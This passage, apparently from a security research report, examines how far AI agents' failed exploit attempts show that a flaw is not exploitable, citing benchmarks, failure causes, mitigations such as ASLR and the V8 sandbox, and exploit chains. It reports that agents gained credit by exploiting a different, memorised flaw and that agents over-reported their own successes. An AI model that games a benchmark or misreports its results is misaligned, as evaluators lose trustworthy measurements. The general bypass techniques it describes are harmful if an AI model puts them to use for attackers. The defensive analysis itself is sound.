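Changes in the setup can matter as much as a change of model. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws in the May study. Neowin's June article, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, gives OpenAI's own figure for the same model as about 26%. Anyone using these scores to judge how fast models are improving should therefore be careful. The setup matters much less for judging whether a flaw is exploitable. If a model finds an exploit when given more time or better instructions, the flaw was exploitable all along and the earlier failure was a miss.

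The pattern is similar on flaws that are not public. OpenAI built an internal test of 22 targets, such as file parsers and network proxies, and all but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one target and Astra into 10, so at least 9 of Sol's 21 failures were misses. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran both models on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra 86, so at least 52 of Sol's 192 failures were misses. The models had to find the flaws in these challenges as well as exploit them, so the misses include failures to notice a flaw.

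Security professionals describe similar reversals in their work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber. The officer said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that its predecessors had not finished in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial for a product announcement, and it gives no numbers, but the testimonial is consistent with the measured results.

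### ExploitBench and the problem of known exploits

ExploitGym's main results come from software with its defences switched off, but Lee and Brumley left them on in ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in V8. The agent receives the patch that fixed each flaw but no input that triggers the flaw. Each run ends after 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning followed by one action. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw and counted the best result.

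Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues put the total at 21 when they include a second set of three runs, in which the test software prompted the model to keep going. None of the eight publicly available models reached code execution in either set of runs, but GPT-5.5 did so once when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Several of these models made partial progress. Opus 4.7, for instance, triggered 24 of the flaws and built primitives inside V8 from 12 of them.

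By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra. Scores on this benchmark include credit for partial progress, so OpenAI's figure of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mean that Sol exploited 78.5% of the flaws. A score of 100%, however, requires the model to reach code execution on all 41 tasks in at least one of its five attempts.

If all 41 flaws are exploitable, Mythos Preview had missed 20 of them, or 49%, after six runs on each. The public models' failures in May were almost no evidence that the flaws were unexploitable. Opus 4.7 exploited none of the 41, which puts the upper 95% limit on its sensitivity at about 7%. Even at that limit, its failure on a flaw would lower a 30% prior probability that the flaw is exploitable only to about 28%. A reader of the May results could easily have concluded from the stalled attempts that V8's defences made the flaws unexploitable.

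Astra may not have exploited all 41 flaws, though. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra received the description and patch for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its code. It still received full credit, because the scoring checks for code execution but not which flaw the model used. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model had seen historical vulnerabilities in training.

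Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had written an unusually reliable exploit for the original flaw, CVE-2023-6702, months before Astra failed to exploit it. Astra's failure was therefore a miss, even though Astra is the stronger model and had a perfect overall score. This gives teams with access to both models a reason to keep the older model's results when a new one arrives.

Lee and Brumley considered the risk that models would copy published exploits. Their test changes the memory layout between rounds, so exploits with fixed addresses fail. They found 429 submissions with such addresses and credited none of them. The models seemed to recall general techniques, as a human expert would, rather than complete exploits. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation, and changing the memory layout would not stop a model from switching to another flaw it has memorised.

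*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test that OpenAI built to reduce this problem. It uses 20 serious, recently disclosed V8 flaws from June to August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra's success rate was 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the 300-turn limit. Since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number, the score is presumably an average over several attempts per flaw.

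Memorised exploits don't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the new test is also stricter. It counts only code execution through the specified flaw, and its targets include official Chrome releases. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under these conditions, so Astra's miss rate per attempt on exploitable flaws is at most 61% and could be much lower. Even so, 39% is a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do on a serious, newly reported V8 flaw.

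As models improve, limits that once made no difference start to cause misses. In May, Lee and Brumley saw no sign that a limit of 300 turns was holding the public models back, since failed runs did not cluster at the limit. A few months later, relaxing the limit doubled Sol's score on the recent flaws. ExploitGym's time curves show the same difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

A tool's best result over several runs overstates its sensitivity in a single run. Mythos Preview succeeded in two out of three runs on the typical flaw it exploited in ExploitBench. Irregular found a similar gap when it tested Astra on 10 simulated multi-step attacks. Astra solved 9 of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A team that runs an agent once per flaw but takes the agent's sensitivity from a best-of-five score will treat each failure as stronger evidence against exploitability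 than it is.

### From benchmarks to a company's backlog

Benchmark flaws are not a random sample of the findings a company receives. ExploitGym's flaws are mostly memory errors in open-source code, and it excludes Windows, iOS and Android. It also has no web applications with faulty access rules. Such flaws can make up a large part of a company's reports, and ExploitGym's miss rate is weak evidence of how often tools miss them. AXE's 70% miss rate is for more similar flaws, but it comes from only 40 flaws and one system.

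Automated tools probably miss more exploitable memory errors in practice than in the benchmarks. ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, and ExploitBench gives it the patch, but a scanner's report may contain neither. Most of the ExploitGym results also come from runs with the defences off.

The known exploitable flaws in ExploitGym, like the kernel flaws that Pu and colleagues used, are only those that a person or model has already exploited. The rise from 239 to about 368 shows how many exploitable flaws such a count can leave out.

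Training data creates a related bias. If a model's training data described a flaw or its exploit, the model may succeed on that flaw without being equally good at new ones. The success still proves that the old flaw is exploitable, so the minimum counts above still hold, but the model's sensitivity on a new flaw may be lower than its score. Wang and colleagues think the problem is smaller for ExploitGym, because complete exploits for most of its flaws are not public. They also instructed their judge to reject runs that reproduced a known public exploit.

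A company may also be using a different version of the tool from the one in the published results. OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, and at launch the standard version refused to write exploits. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that ExploitGym results improve with more reasoning effort, so a team that runs the same model on a lower reasoning setting will probably miss more exploitable flaws.

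An average GPT-5.5 attempt in ExploitGym cost about $35, so one attempt on each of 1,000 findings would cost around $35,000. In ExploitBench, an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $30 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was 85% cheaper, but its failures on hardened targets like V8 provide almost no information about whether a vulnerability is exploitable.

Some differences work in the company's favour. Wang and colleagues gave every model general instructions and no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities, and they expect that better tools and more attempts would raise the success rates. A company that knows its own software well can provide both, and can let an agent run for longer on the flaws that matter most. Whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages depends on the company, so it can't be determined from published scores. A company can test this by copying OpenAI's approach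 to recent flaws. It would collect vulnerabilities that it has fixed since the model's training data ended and for which its own engineers have written exploits, then count how many the tool fails to exploit.

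## Why do attempts fail when an exploit exists?

A team can often learn more about a single failure from its log than from a miss rate, which is an average over many attempts, because misses have a few common causes and most of them leave traces. An attempt on an exploitable flaw succeeds only if the vulnerable software is running and the model agrees to do the work, understands the flaw, keeps going, and has enough time and money. The test must also recognise the success.

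Suppose each of these six steps has a 90% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones did. The sensitivity is then 0.9^6, or about 53%, and a failed attempt lowers the probability that the flaw is exploitable from 30% to about 17%. If we can confirm from the log that five of the six steps went right, and those five would have gone right just as often for an unexploitable flaw, the failure lowers the probability from 30% to about 4%.

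### The target was never properly built

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the affected software and tries to reproduce the flaw. It reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws, though some of these reproductions only caused a crash and were not full exploits. Of the 413 failures, Shaikh reports that 110 occurred during setup, 198 hit the time or cost limit, and 52 came from other errors in the virtual machine or the model. That leaves only 53 for all other reasons, including flaws that nobody could reproduce.

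Setting up old software is hard to automate. In a pilot with 60 flaws, the best model tested as a setup agent built the right environment for 32. The researchers saw three recurring mistakes. When a build failed, the agent sometimes wrote a simplified imitation of the software and used that instead. It sometimes installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one. It also assumed that a server had started without checking. Installing the latest version is probably the hardest mistake to notice later, because that version usually contains the patch and the attack fails just as it would against a well-defended product.

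Shaikh's FORGE also fails mainly at building, although it has to build only a small test application. Of its 194 failures, 179 happened before it had a working application to attack. In the other 15, it attacked a running application and found no evidence of the flaw. CVE-GENIE had reproduced 89 of the flaws on which FORGE failed, so FORGE's miss rate is at least 18%. Of those 89 misses, 79 were build failures.

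A log can contain a confident report of a successful setup without any proof. The output of a version command and a normal reply from the server would be good proof. A stronger check is to run an input known to trigger the vulnerability against both the vulnerable and patched builds and confirm that they behave differently. If a team has no such input, it should at least confirm that the suspect code is present in the copy under test.

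### The model refused, or a filter blocked it

Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym under special access programmes, in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters that normally block attack-related requests. The programmes do not remove refusals that a model has learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks, which accounts for only about 4% of its failures. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 23.

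The default filters that ordinary customers face had a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned them back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of the runs before the agent used any tools. In the other runs, the agent made 4.4 valid requests on average and never got past exploring the target. With the filters off, the same model had exploited 120 flaws. A team that ran the filtered version on its backlog would see every attempt fail and learn nothing about which flaws are exploitable.

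Anyone who checks the logs can easily recognise a run that has no tool calls or ends in a refusal. Runs that the filters stopped later are harder to spot because their logs contain some real activity. The simplest check is to run the model on a flaw with a known exploit, using the same account and settings. If the model will not work on that flaw either, the team needs different access before it can draw conclusions from any failure.

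### The agent misunderstood the flaw

Sajadi and colleagues examined why AXE failed to exploit 28 of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench. Two researchers read the logs of 25 failed runs and labelled the causes, often giving one run several labels. In 15 runs, the agent had misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In 11, it attacked the wrong part of the application or used the wrong kind of request, and in 11 it did not meet a precondition, such as logging in with the right role. Badly built requests or attack inputs played a part in only 6.

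In two of these runs, the agent failed because of a misunderstanding, but someone skimming the logs might conclude that the application had blocked the attack. One run targeted a flaw that an attacker can exploit only after changing a setting that restricts code execution. The application reported that the current configuration blocked the attack, but the agent kept repeating the blocked step and never looked for the setting. In the other run, the agent sent malformed requests, got no useful reply, took this as a sign of a defence and sent the same requests again.

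AXE ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are newer but also well behind the current models. Three penetration testing systems, which simulate attacks to find a computer system's weaknesses, attempted 20 web flaws with known exploits, and 291 of 360 runs failed. In 39% of the failures, the main obstacle was finding the service or page through which an attacker could reach the flaw. In another 35%, it was triggering the exploit.

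Most often, in 81% of the failed runs, the agent had roughly the right idea but could not turn it into a valid sequence of steps. In 43%, it connected the flaw to the wrong component, page or precondition. One agent mistook a flaw in the monitoring program Zabbix for one in the database tool phpMyAdmin and repeatedly looked for phpMyAdmin pages. In 56%, the agent relied on a command, file or library that its environment lacked. Two annotators assigned these overlapping labels with only moderate to good agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

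A better model fixed some of these problems, but not in every system. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 doubled the share of tasks that PentestAgent solved within three attempts, from 25% to 50%, but another system, EnIGMA, stayed at 45%. So the miss rate also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. An earlier benchmark, *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It found that the system PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% when software did.

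Signs of a misunderstanding include requests to pages that do not exist, a product name that doesn't match the report, and the same failed step repeated many times. The most direct check is whether the suspect code ran. Coverage tools, which record the lines that a program executes, can show this, and Lee and Brumley use one as the first step of their scale in ExploitBench. If the code never ran, the attempt did not test the flaw. Someone who knows the application then has to find out whether the agent missed a route to that code or no route exists.

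### The agent gave up, or attacked something else

Some runs end because the agent decides that the flaw is not exploitable. Wang and colleagues found from their logs that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early for this reason. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes and 54 model calls on each flaw, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, spent 67 minutes and 286 calls. Opus 4.7 missed 232 (97%) of the flaws known to be exploitable. The study does not report how many of these it had explicitly declared unexploitable, so the error rate of its verdicts is unknown, but a verdict reached so quickly by a model that misses so many exploitable flaws deserves very little weight.

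An agent can also leave the assigned flaw for an easier one. In 90 of its ExploitGym runs, GPT-5.5 gained code execution through a different flaw, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 69. Most often, the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw close to the assigned one. Such a run counts as a failure for the assigned flaw, but the agent may have hardly tried to exploit it. The team also learns of another flaw to fix.

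Lee and Brumley tested whether prompting an agent to continue helps. Their standard instructions already told the models not to give up. In a second set of runs, the test software added three kinds of reminder, which they call nudges. After 50 turns without a submission, the software asked the model to submit what it had. At three quarters of the turn limit, it told the model to concentrate on the most advanced step still within reach. If the model stopped by itself, the software asked it to carry on.

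The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model built at least one exploit primitive inside V8.

| Model | Standard runs | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most from the nudges. It also reached 20 flaws without them when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, at about a fifth of the cost, so the standard runs understated what it could do. Gemini did much worse with nudges, partly because failed connections to the model ended about three times as many of its runs early. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws with nudges, down from 18, even though it built primitives on slightly more. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since each set had only three runs per flaw.

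Nudging is worth trying, but a team should test it on known exploitable flaws before relying on it. When an agent gives up early, its log ends with a verdict and much of its budget is unused. A reviewer should check whether the agent based that verdict on something it observed. In three of the AXE runs, the agent had assumed a defence that did not exist.

### Time, money or turns ran out

CVE-GENIE had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes per flaw. Its developers chose these figures after a pilot in which successful runs averaged about $2 and 18 minutes. The most expensive successful run cost $6, so the $5 limit would have stopped it.

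About 80% of the 198 runs that hit a limit had run out of money. In roughly 41% of those, the agent was still trying to build the software, and in the rest it was working on the exploit. So about 65 of the runs that look like unfinished exploits were failures to build. The agents never got past the build stage for any of the flaws in the forum software Discourse, because its installation guide was on an external website that they could not open.

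An agent with too little information about a flaw can also run out of budget before it finds an exploit. CVE-GENIE consistently reproduced a set of 15 easy flaws when it had the full public record. Without the developers' patches, it reproduced 10 of them, because the agents had to search through more code and often ran out of money. With only the short CVE description, it reproduced 9. A spending limit that is adequate for detailed reports may be too low for a one-line scanner warning.

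More time can turn many failures into successes. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama gave two agents 28 challenges from hacking competitions. Such challenges are built to be solvable, so every failure meant that an agent had missed an exploit that existed. With up to three attempts of one hour each, Anthropic's Claude Code solved 11 and OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 16. When the researchers reran the unsolved challenges with two hours per attempt, the totals rose to 16 and 23. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the longer limit.

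The end of the log can help a team judge whether more time would be useful. If the agent was still gaining new powers over the program shortly before the time limit, the run was probably unfinished. More time would have been little use in a run that Fujiwara and colleagues describe. Triggering the flaw damaged the program's records of free memory, which made every later step fail, but the agent did not recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach. A person who spotted the damage might have found a way round it.

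### The test did not recognise a success

ExploitGym counts only code execution as a success, which can hide a lot of partial progress. In ExploitBench's runs with nudges, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws, but on 27 it gained at least one power outside V8's sandbox, such as learning where the program's memory is located or reading any part of it. A test of code execution would count the other 11 as failures, although some may already have given an attacker something valuable.

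Tests can also reject an exploit that would be good enough for an attacker. ExploitBench gives credit only if the exploit works in all three rounds with different memory layouts, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one that works one time in three. The usual crash detectors miss many flaws in V8's compiler because these flaws make it produce wrong code without crashing.

Some tests use AI models as judges, and the judges make mistakes too. CVE-GENIE's judges were better at rejecting bad results than at accepting good ones, which reduced false successes but also discarded some valid reproductions. When its developers tried OpenAI's o3 as a judge of exploits, it rejected correct ones and gave too much weight to code formatting. One automatically written test stopped after 20 seconds and could have missed a crash that took longer.

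A team can check for this by running a known exploit through the test and confirming that the test records a success. Before the run, the team should also list the outcomes that would be harmful in its own product.

### The exploit itself was broken

After a serious flaw becomes public, many teams test their own servers with an exploit they found on the internet. The attempt may fail only because the exploit is faulty.

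Fake exploits were a concern with React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in the web framework React that became public in December 2025. The flaw let attackers run code on affected servers without logging in. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered it, warned that many of the supposed exploits circulating in the first days were not genuine. They worked only if a developer had deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions, such as running system commands, which the real flaw did not require. He worried that people would test their servers with these exploits and wrongly conclude that the servers were not vulnerable.

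AI agents write broken exploits as well. When CVE-GENIE had only the short description of a flaw in a Python library, its first run failed to produce an input that triggered the flaw, but a second run from scratch succeeded. In either case, the team should first try the exploit on a fresh copy of the vulnerable version. If it fails there too, its failure on the team's own server is no evidence that the server is safe.

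### Designing a test whose failure deserves weight

Positive controls catch several of these problems at once, if they go through the same setup, account, limits and success check as the flaw under test. Ideally, they are also the same type of flaw in the same product. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's successes similarly showed that the environment allowed complete exploits within 300 turns, which ruled out an impossible test as the reason the weaker models failed. But a control cannot reveal a mistake that affects only the new target, such as the wrong version of one package, so the team still has to check that build separately.

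A few controls are enough to find a broken test, but not to measure sensitivity precisely. If a tool succeeds on five out of five controls, its sensitivity could still be as low as about 55%, using the 95% limit from the exact form of the rule of three. The controls should also be hard enough, because success on a simple web flaw reveals little about a tool's ability to exploit a race condition in an operating system.

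The account needs permission for exploit work. The team should also use more than one model, even if the others are weaker, because in ExploitGym's two-hour runs the five weakest models exploited 4 flaws that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had missed.

Retries help most when something differs from the earlier attempt. CVE-GENIE's successes kept increasing until the seventh round of runs, mainly because the setup sometimes worked on a later try. In one case, an agent had damaged its own environment by changing a system setting, and a run in a clean environment succeeded. But a run with no memory of earlier ones can repeat their failures, and Yu and colleagues found that 36% of failed runs repeated a path that had already failed in another run of the same task.

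Fujiwara and colleagues gave the agents the logs of their own failed attempts. On eight of the hardest challenges, the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five challenges they had not solved before. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a good way to retry is to start in a new environment and keep the logs. If an agent still fails after seeing what went wrong, that is probably better evidence that the vulnerability is not exploitable than a failure in another identical run.

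The test should record the furthest stage each run reached, but the agent's own account of this is unreliable. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. In ExploitBench, the test program checks each step instead. For example, to confirm that an agent can read any part of memory, the program places a random number outside the sandbox and checks that the exploit returns it.

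An expert should then read the logs for the flaws that matter most. Fujiwara and colleagues had two people with at least five years' exploitation experience identify the last stage each failed run completed. This takes too long for a whole backlog, but a reviewer with a list of common causes can quickly dismiss many uninformative failures. The reviewer needs to judge whether the test was fair, which is easier than judging whether an exploit exists. Experienced researchers had rated some flaws in ExploitBench well below the level of exploitation that Mythos Preview then reached.

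A failed attempt can be evidence for or against exploitability, depending on how the agent failed, which the team can check in the logs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 flaws are exploitable, and the agent runs out of budget after gaining the ability to write to memory on 60 of the exploitable flaws and 15 of the others. A flaw with this kind of failure then has an 80% chance of being exploitable, compared with 30% before the attempt. The team should treat the attempt as an unfinished exploit and either give the agent more time or fix the flaw.

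In another run, the agent may conclude that the attacker cannot influence the value the attack needs to change. Suppose it makes this argument for 350 of the 700 unexploitable flaws and wrongly for 15 of the exploitable ones. A flaw with this argument against it then has about a 4% chance of being exploitable. The argument is much stronger evidence than an ordinary failure because it makes a claim about the program that someone else can check. The reviewer should ask which lines of code determine the value and whether the agent considered every route by which input could reach it.

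## Does a mitigation that stopped the tool also stop an attacker?

A failed exploitation attempt looks more reassuring when the log shows that a mitigation stopped the tool than when it shows no clear reason for the failure. How reassuring it should be depends on the mitigation and the attacker.

### What the main mitigations do

An attacker who can overwrite some of a program's memory usually needs to know where its code and data are to exploit it. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts them at different addresses each time the program starts. The attacker can still corrupt memory, but a wrong guess at an address usually just crashes the program.

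Stack canaries protect a function's return address, the place where the program continues after the function finishes. When a program calls a function, it stores this address on the stack, close to the function's own data. An attacker who writes past the end of that data can change the return address and take control when the function finishes. To prevent this, the compiler can put a secret value, the canary, between the data and the return address. The program checks the canary before returning and stops if it has changed. A canary does not help if the flaw corrupts memory elsewhere.

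The V8 heap sandbox is designed on the assumption that attackers will corrupt JavaScript objects. It keeps these objects in a separate region and replaces the raw addresses inside them with positions in a table, so a corrupted object cannot point directly at the rest of the process's memory.

Another Linux defence, kernel address randomisation (KASLR), loads the kernel at a different address at each boot. Administrators can also restrict user namespaces, which give an ordinary process administrator-like powers inside a private environment, such as the power to mount file systems. Those powers let the process reach kernel code that it otherwise could not, so the restriction stops an attacker from reaching a flaw in that code.

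### Barriers and obstacles

Some defences are barriers, which make an attack impossible, and others are obstacles, which only make it harder. The same flaw can face a barrier on one device and an obstacle on another. CVE-2025-54957 is a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder that most Android phones run on incoming audio messages before the user opens them. Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, exploited it on the Pixel 9. In a later post in the same series, Google Project Zero (2026) reports that it has not managed to do so on Macs or iPhones. The decoder on those devices includes a check, added by the compiler, that prevents the flaw from writing outside its buffer. This check is a barrier because the attacker cannot make the write at all, so retries and better guesses do not help.

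On the Pixel 9, random memory layout slowed the exploit but did not stop it. The exploit had to guess part of an address from 16 possible values. After a wrong guess, the decoder crashed and restarted about three seconds later, so an attacker who kept resending the message would succeed in under a minute on average. A test that ran this working exploit once would record a failure 15 times out of 16. If a benchmark required success in three random layouts in a row, as ExploitBench does, the exploit would pass about once in 4,096 tries.

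Other obstacles delay an attacker by weeks. Google Project Zero estimates that it spent eight person-weeks exploiting the Dolby flaw and three on a basic exploit for a second flaw, which gave control of the kernel. Two defences were missing or ineffective on the Pixel 9. A policy limiting the requests the decoder process can make to the kernel would have added at least a month, and effective KASLR would have added about six weeks. Together they would have roughly doubled the work, and the team says that it might then not have pursued the second exploit. In that case, the record would have shown a failure only because the team decided not to spend the time.

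Experts disagree about how to classify KASLR. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, distinguish defences that mostly add friction from "hard barriers", and count KASLR as a hard barrier. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) argues that nobody should rely on it against an attacker who can already run programs on the device, although it still matters against remote attackers. Because a leaked address defeats KASLR, it is better described as an obstacle than a hard barrier, though it can be hard to overcome. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

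AI agents reduce the effort needed to overcome some obstacles, especially those that consist of tedious work. Carlini and colleagues expect such defences to become considerably weaker, and *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* already calls them useless against agents. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) tested agents on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, across six scenarios with different combinations of defences and goals. An agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six, and one using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in four.

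In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file despite random memory layout, a sandbox and several other defences, in a version of QuickJS with its file functions removed. This took just over three hours and 50 million tokens. Heelan had set a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which was enough for the other scenarios. With that limit here, the run would have failed and the defences would have appeared to hold. The agents used known gaps in the defences and did not find new ways to break them. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, so the results may not carry over to browsers.

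Some evidence comes from harder targets. Seunghyun Lee, who co-developed ExploitBench, and the person who wrote an existing exploit had once dismissed a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee's account of Mythos Preview later carrying out that plan. *Apple M5, Mythos, and the New Speed of Exploit Development*, published by the security testing vendor Penligent, describes another case, in which a small team called Calif took control of the macOS kernel with Apple's hardware memory protection switched on. Calif reported that the work took five days with help from Mythos Preview, and that getting past the hardware protection still required human expertise. When Penligent described the case, Calif was withholding the details until Apple had fixed the flaws, and nobody outside the team had publicly reproduced the exploit.

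### ExploitGym with the defences on

ExploitGym has the best measurements of how often mitigations stop AI agents. Wang and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved with the defences off and reran them with the defences on. The table shows the number of successful exploits before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
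| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Together, the seven models had 369 successful exploits with the defences off and 69 with them on, a fall of about 81%. The four weakest models had none with the defences on. This is a good reason for a team choosing what to fix this week to take mitigations into account.

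However, the stronger models adapted. At least 50 different flaws were exploitable with the defences on: 25 in ordinary programs, 17 in V8 and 8 in the kernel. Agents got past random memory layout by changing only part of an address and guessing a few bits, much as the Dolby exploit did. They escaped the V8 sandbox by known routes. They got past KASLR either by using kernel data that an attacker can exploit without knowing the random address, or by leaking the address through hardware side effects.

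The table also makes the mitigations look somewhat more effective than they were, because each rerun was a new attempt and some new attempts fail even without defences. For a separate six-hour run of Mythos Preview with the defences off, Wang and colleagues' time curve shows 127 successes after two hours, compared with 157 in the main run. The model therefore failed to repeat at least 30 of its original successes in the same time. If the reruns with defences also had two hours, their 45 successes should be compared with at most 127, which means that at least 35% survived, not 29%.

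More time would probably have raised that share, since Mythos Preview reached 204 successes by the end of the six-hour run. Defences add steps to an exploit, so a time limit is likely to matter more when they are on. A flaw counted as blocked in the table may still be exploitable with a longer run or a second attempt.

Switching models can also reveal a bypass. With the defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited eight kernel flaws and Mythos Preview only three, so GPT-5.5 exploited at least five that Mythos Preview did not. A weak model's failure is very little evidence that a mitigation works. GPT-5.4 exploited 3 of the 50 or more flaws that some model could exploit with the defences on, so its sensitivity was at most 6%. If a flaw had a 30% prior probability of being exploitable under those conditions, a failure by GPT-5.4 would lower that probability only to about 29%. GPT-5.5's sensitivity was at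 most 42%, so its failure would lower the probability to no less than 20%.

With the defences off, GPT-5.4 could exploit the V8 flaw that crashed only a debug build, but with them on it could not. The working exploit took 71 minutes and cost about $16. It relied on memory addresses that GPT-5.4 could work out reliably, and on a forged object that pointed outside the region where V8 keeps JavaScript objects. According to Wang and colleagues, random memory layout made the addresses unreliable, and the sandboxes blocked the forged object and the final jump to the command.

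The defences targeted later steps of the exploit and did not fix the V8 bug that let the agent read past the end of an object. In the reruns, none of GPT-5.4's 15 V8 exploits worked, while 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 still did. GPT-5.4's failure is therefore weak evidence that a better attacker would fail on the same bug.

### Flaws in combination

To exploit that V8 flaw with the defences on, an attacker would need to learn memory addresses and escape the sandbox. Other flaws can make both possible, and attackers often chain flaws so that each provides what the next one requires. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain full control of a machine. In one, it used the first flaw to defeat KASLR, the second to read an important piece of kernel data and the third to write to memory that the kernel had already released.

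Two bugs that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Mythos Preview found two such bugs in the network code of the operating system OpenBSD. One let a sender supply a starting number outside the valid range, which normally had no effect. The other would crash the system, but only if the number was both below one limit and above a higher one. A number far enough out of range made the arithmetic overflow, so the system treated both conditions as true. Anyone able to connect could then crash it. An agent that tested either bug alone could have correctly reported that it was harmless.

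The Pixel 9 exploit, a well-documented chain from 2025 and 2026, started with the Dolby flaw, which let an attacker run code in the decoder process. That process has limited privileges, but a flaw in the BigWave driver (CVE-2025-36934) then gave the attacker control of the kernel. Together, the two flaws let an attacker take over the phone with an audio message that the user never had to open.

Android first rated both flaws as moderate. Google Project Zero explains that the Dolby flaw was rated this way because the decoder runs in a restricted process, and the driver flaw because an attacker must already be inside a process with access to the driver. Each rating relied on a limit that the other flaw removed. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw as critical. Google raised the driver flaw to high in September 2025, and Android has since changed its rules to rate future flaws like the Dolby one as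 critical. Project Zero reported both flaws in June 2025, but Pixel phones did not receive the fixes until January 2026.

Dolby wrote in its advisory that the risk might increase if an attacker used the flaw alongside other known Pixel vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero objects that attackers need a second flaw to gain full control with almost any modern flaw, and that such flaws are available. Google has detected attackers using 16 Android driver flaws since 2023. A Project Zero member found the BigWave flaw after less than a day of reviewing the driver, although building the analysis tool had taken about four weeks.

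Removing one link in an exploit chain may not protect users for long. The next phone, the Pixel 10, lacked the BigWave driver. According to a summary by the blogger zabuqasem, in *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10*, the researchers quickly found a flaw in another driver to use instead. They also adapted the Dolby exploit to a build with a different defence for return addresses.

Testing findings one at a time therefore understates the risk. Suppose an exploit needs only a leaked address to work, and the same product has 20 other open findings, each with an independent 5% chance of providing one. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. A team can look for such cases by switching off one mitigation at a time and repeating the attempt. If the agent succeeds once it knows the addresses, any flaw that leaks them could complete the exploit.

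A team can also let the agent use other flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. They then asked it to exploit each of the 40, using other flaws if necessary, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. This rate would not apply to an average kernel flaw, because the model had chosen the promising ones.

### A downgrade that appears to have held

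Mitigations can still justify a lower rating. In October 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, learned of a flaw that let an attacker overwrite four bytes on the stack (CVE-2022-3602). They rated it critical and gave several organisations advance notice. Over the next week, some of them examined how common systems arrange the stack. On certain Linux distributions, the four bytes landed in a neighbouring buffer that was not yet in use, so they caused no crash and could not lead to code execution. Many other platforms had stack protections that would usually turn an attack into a crash.

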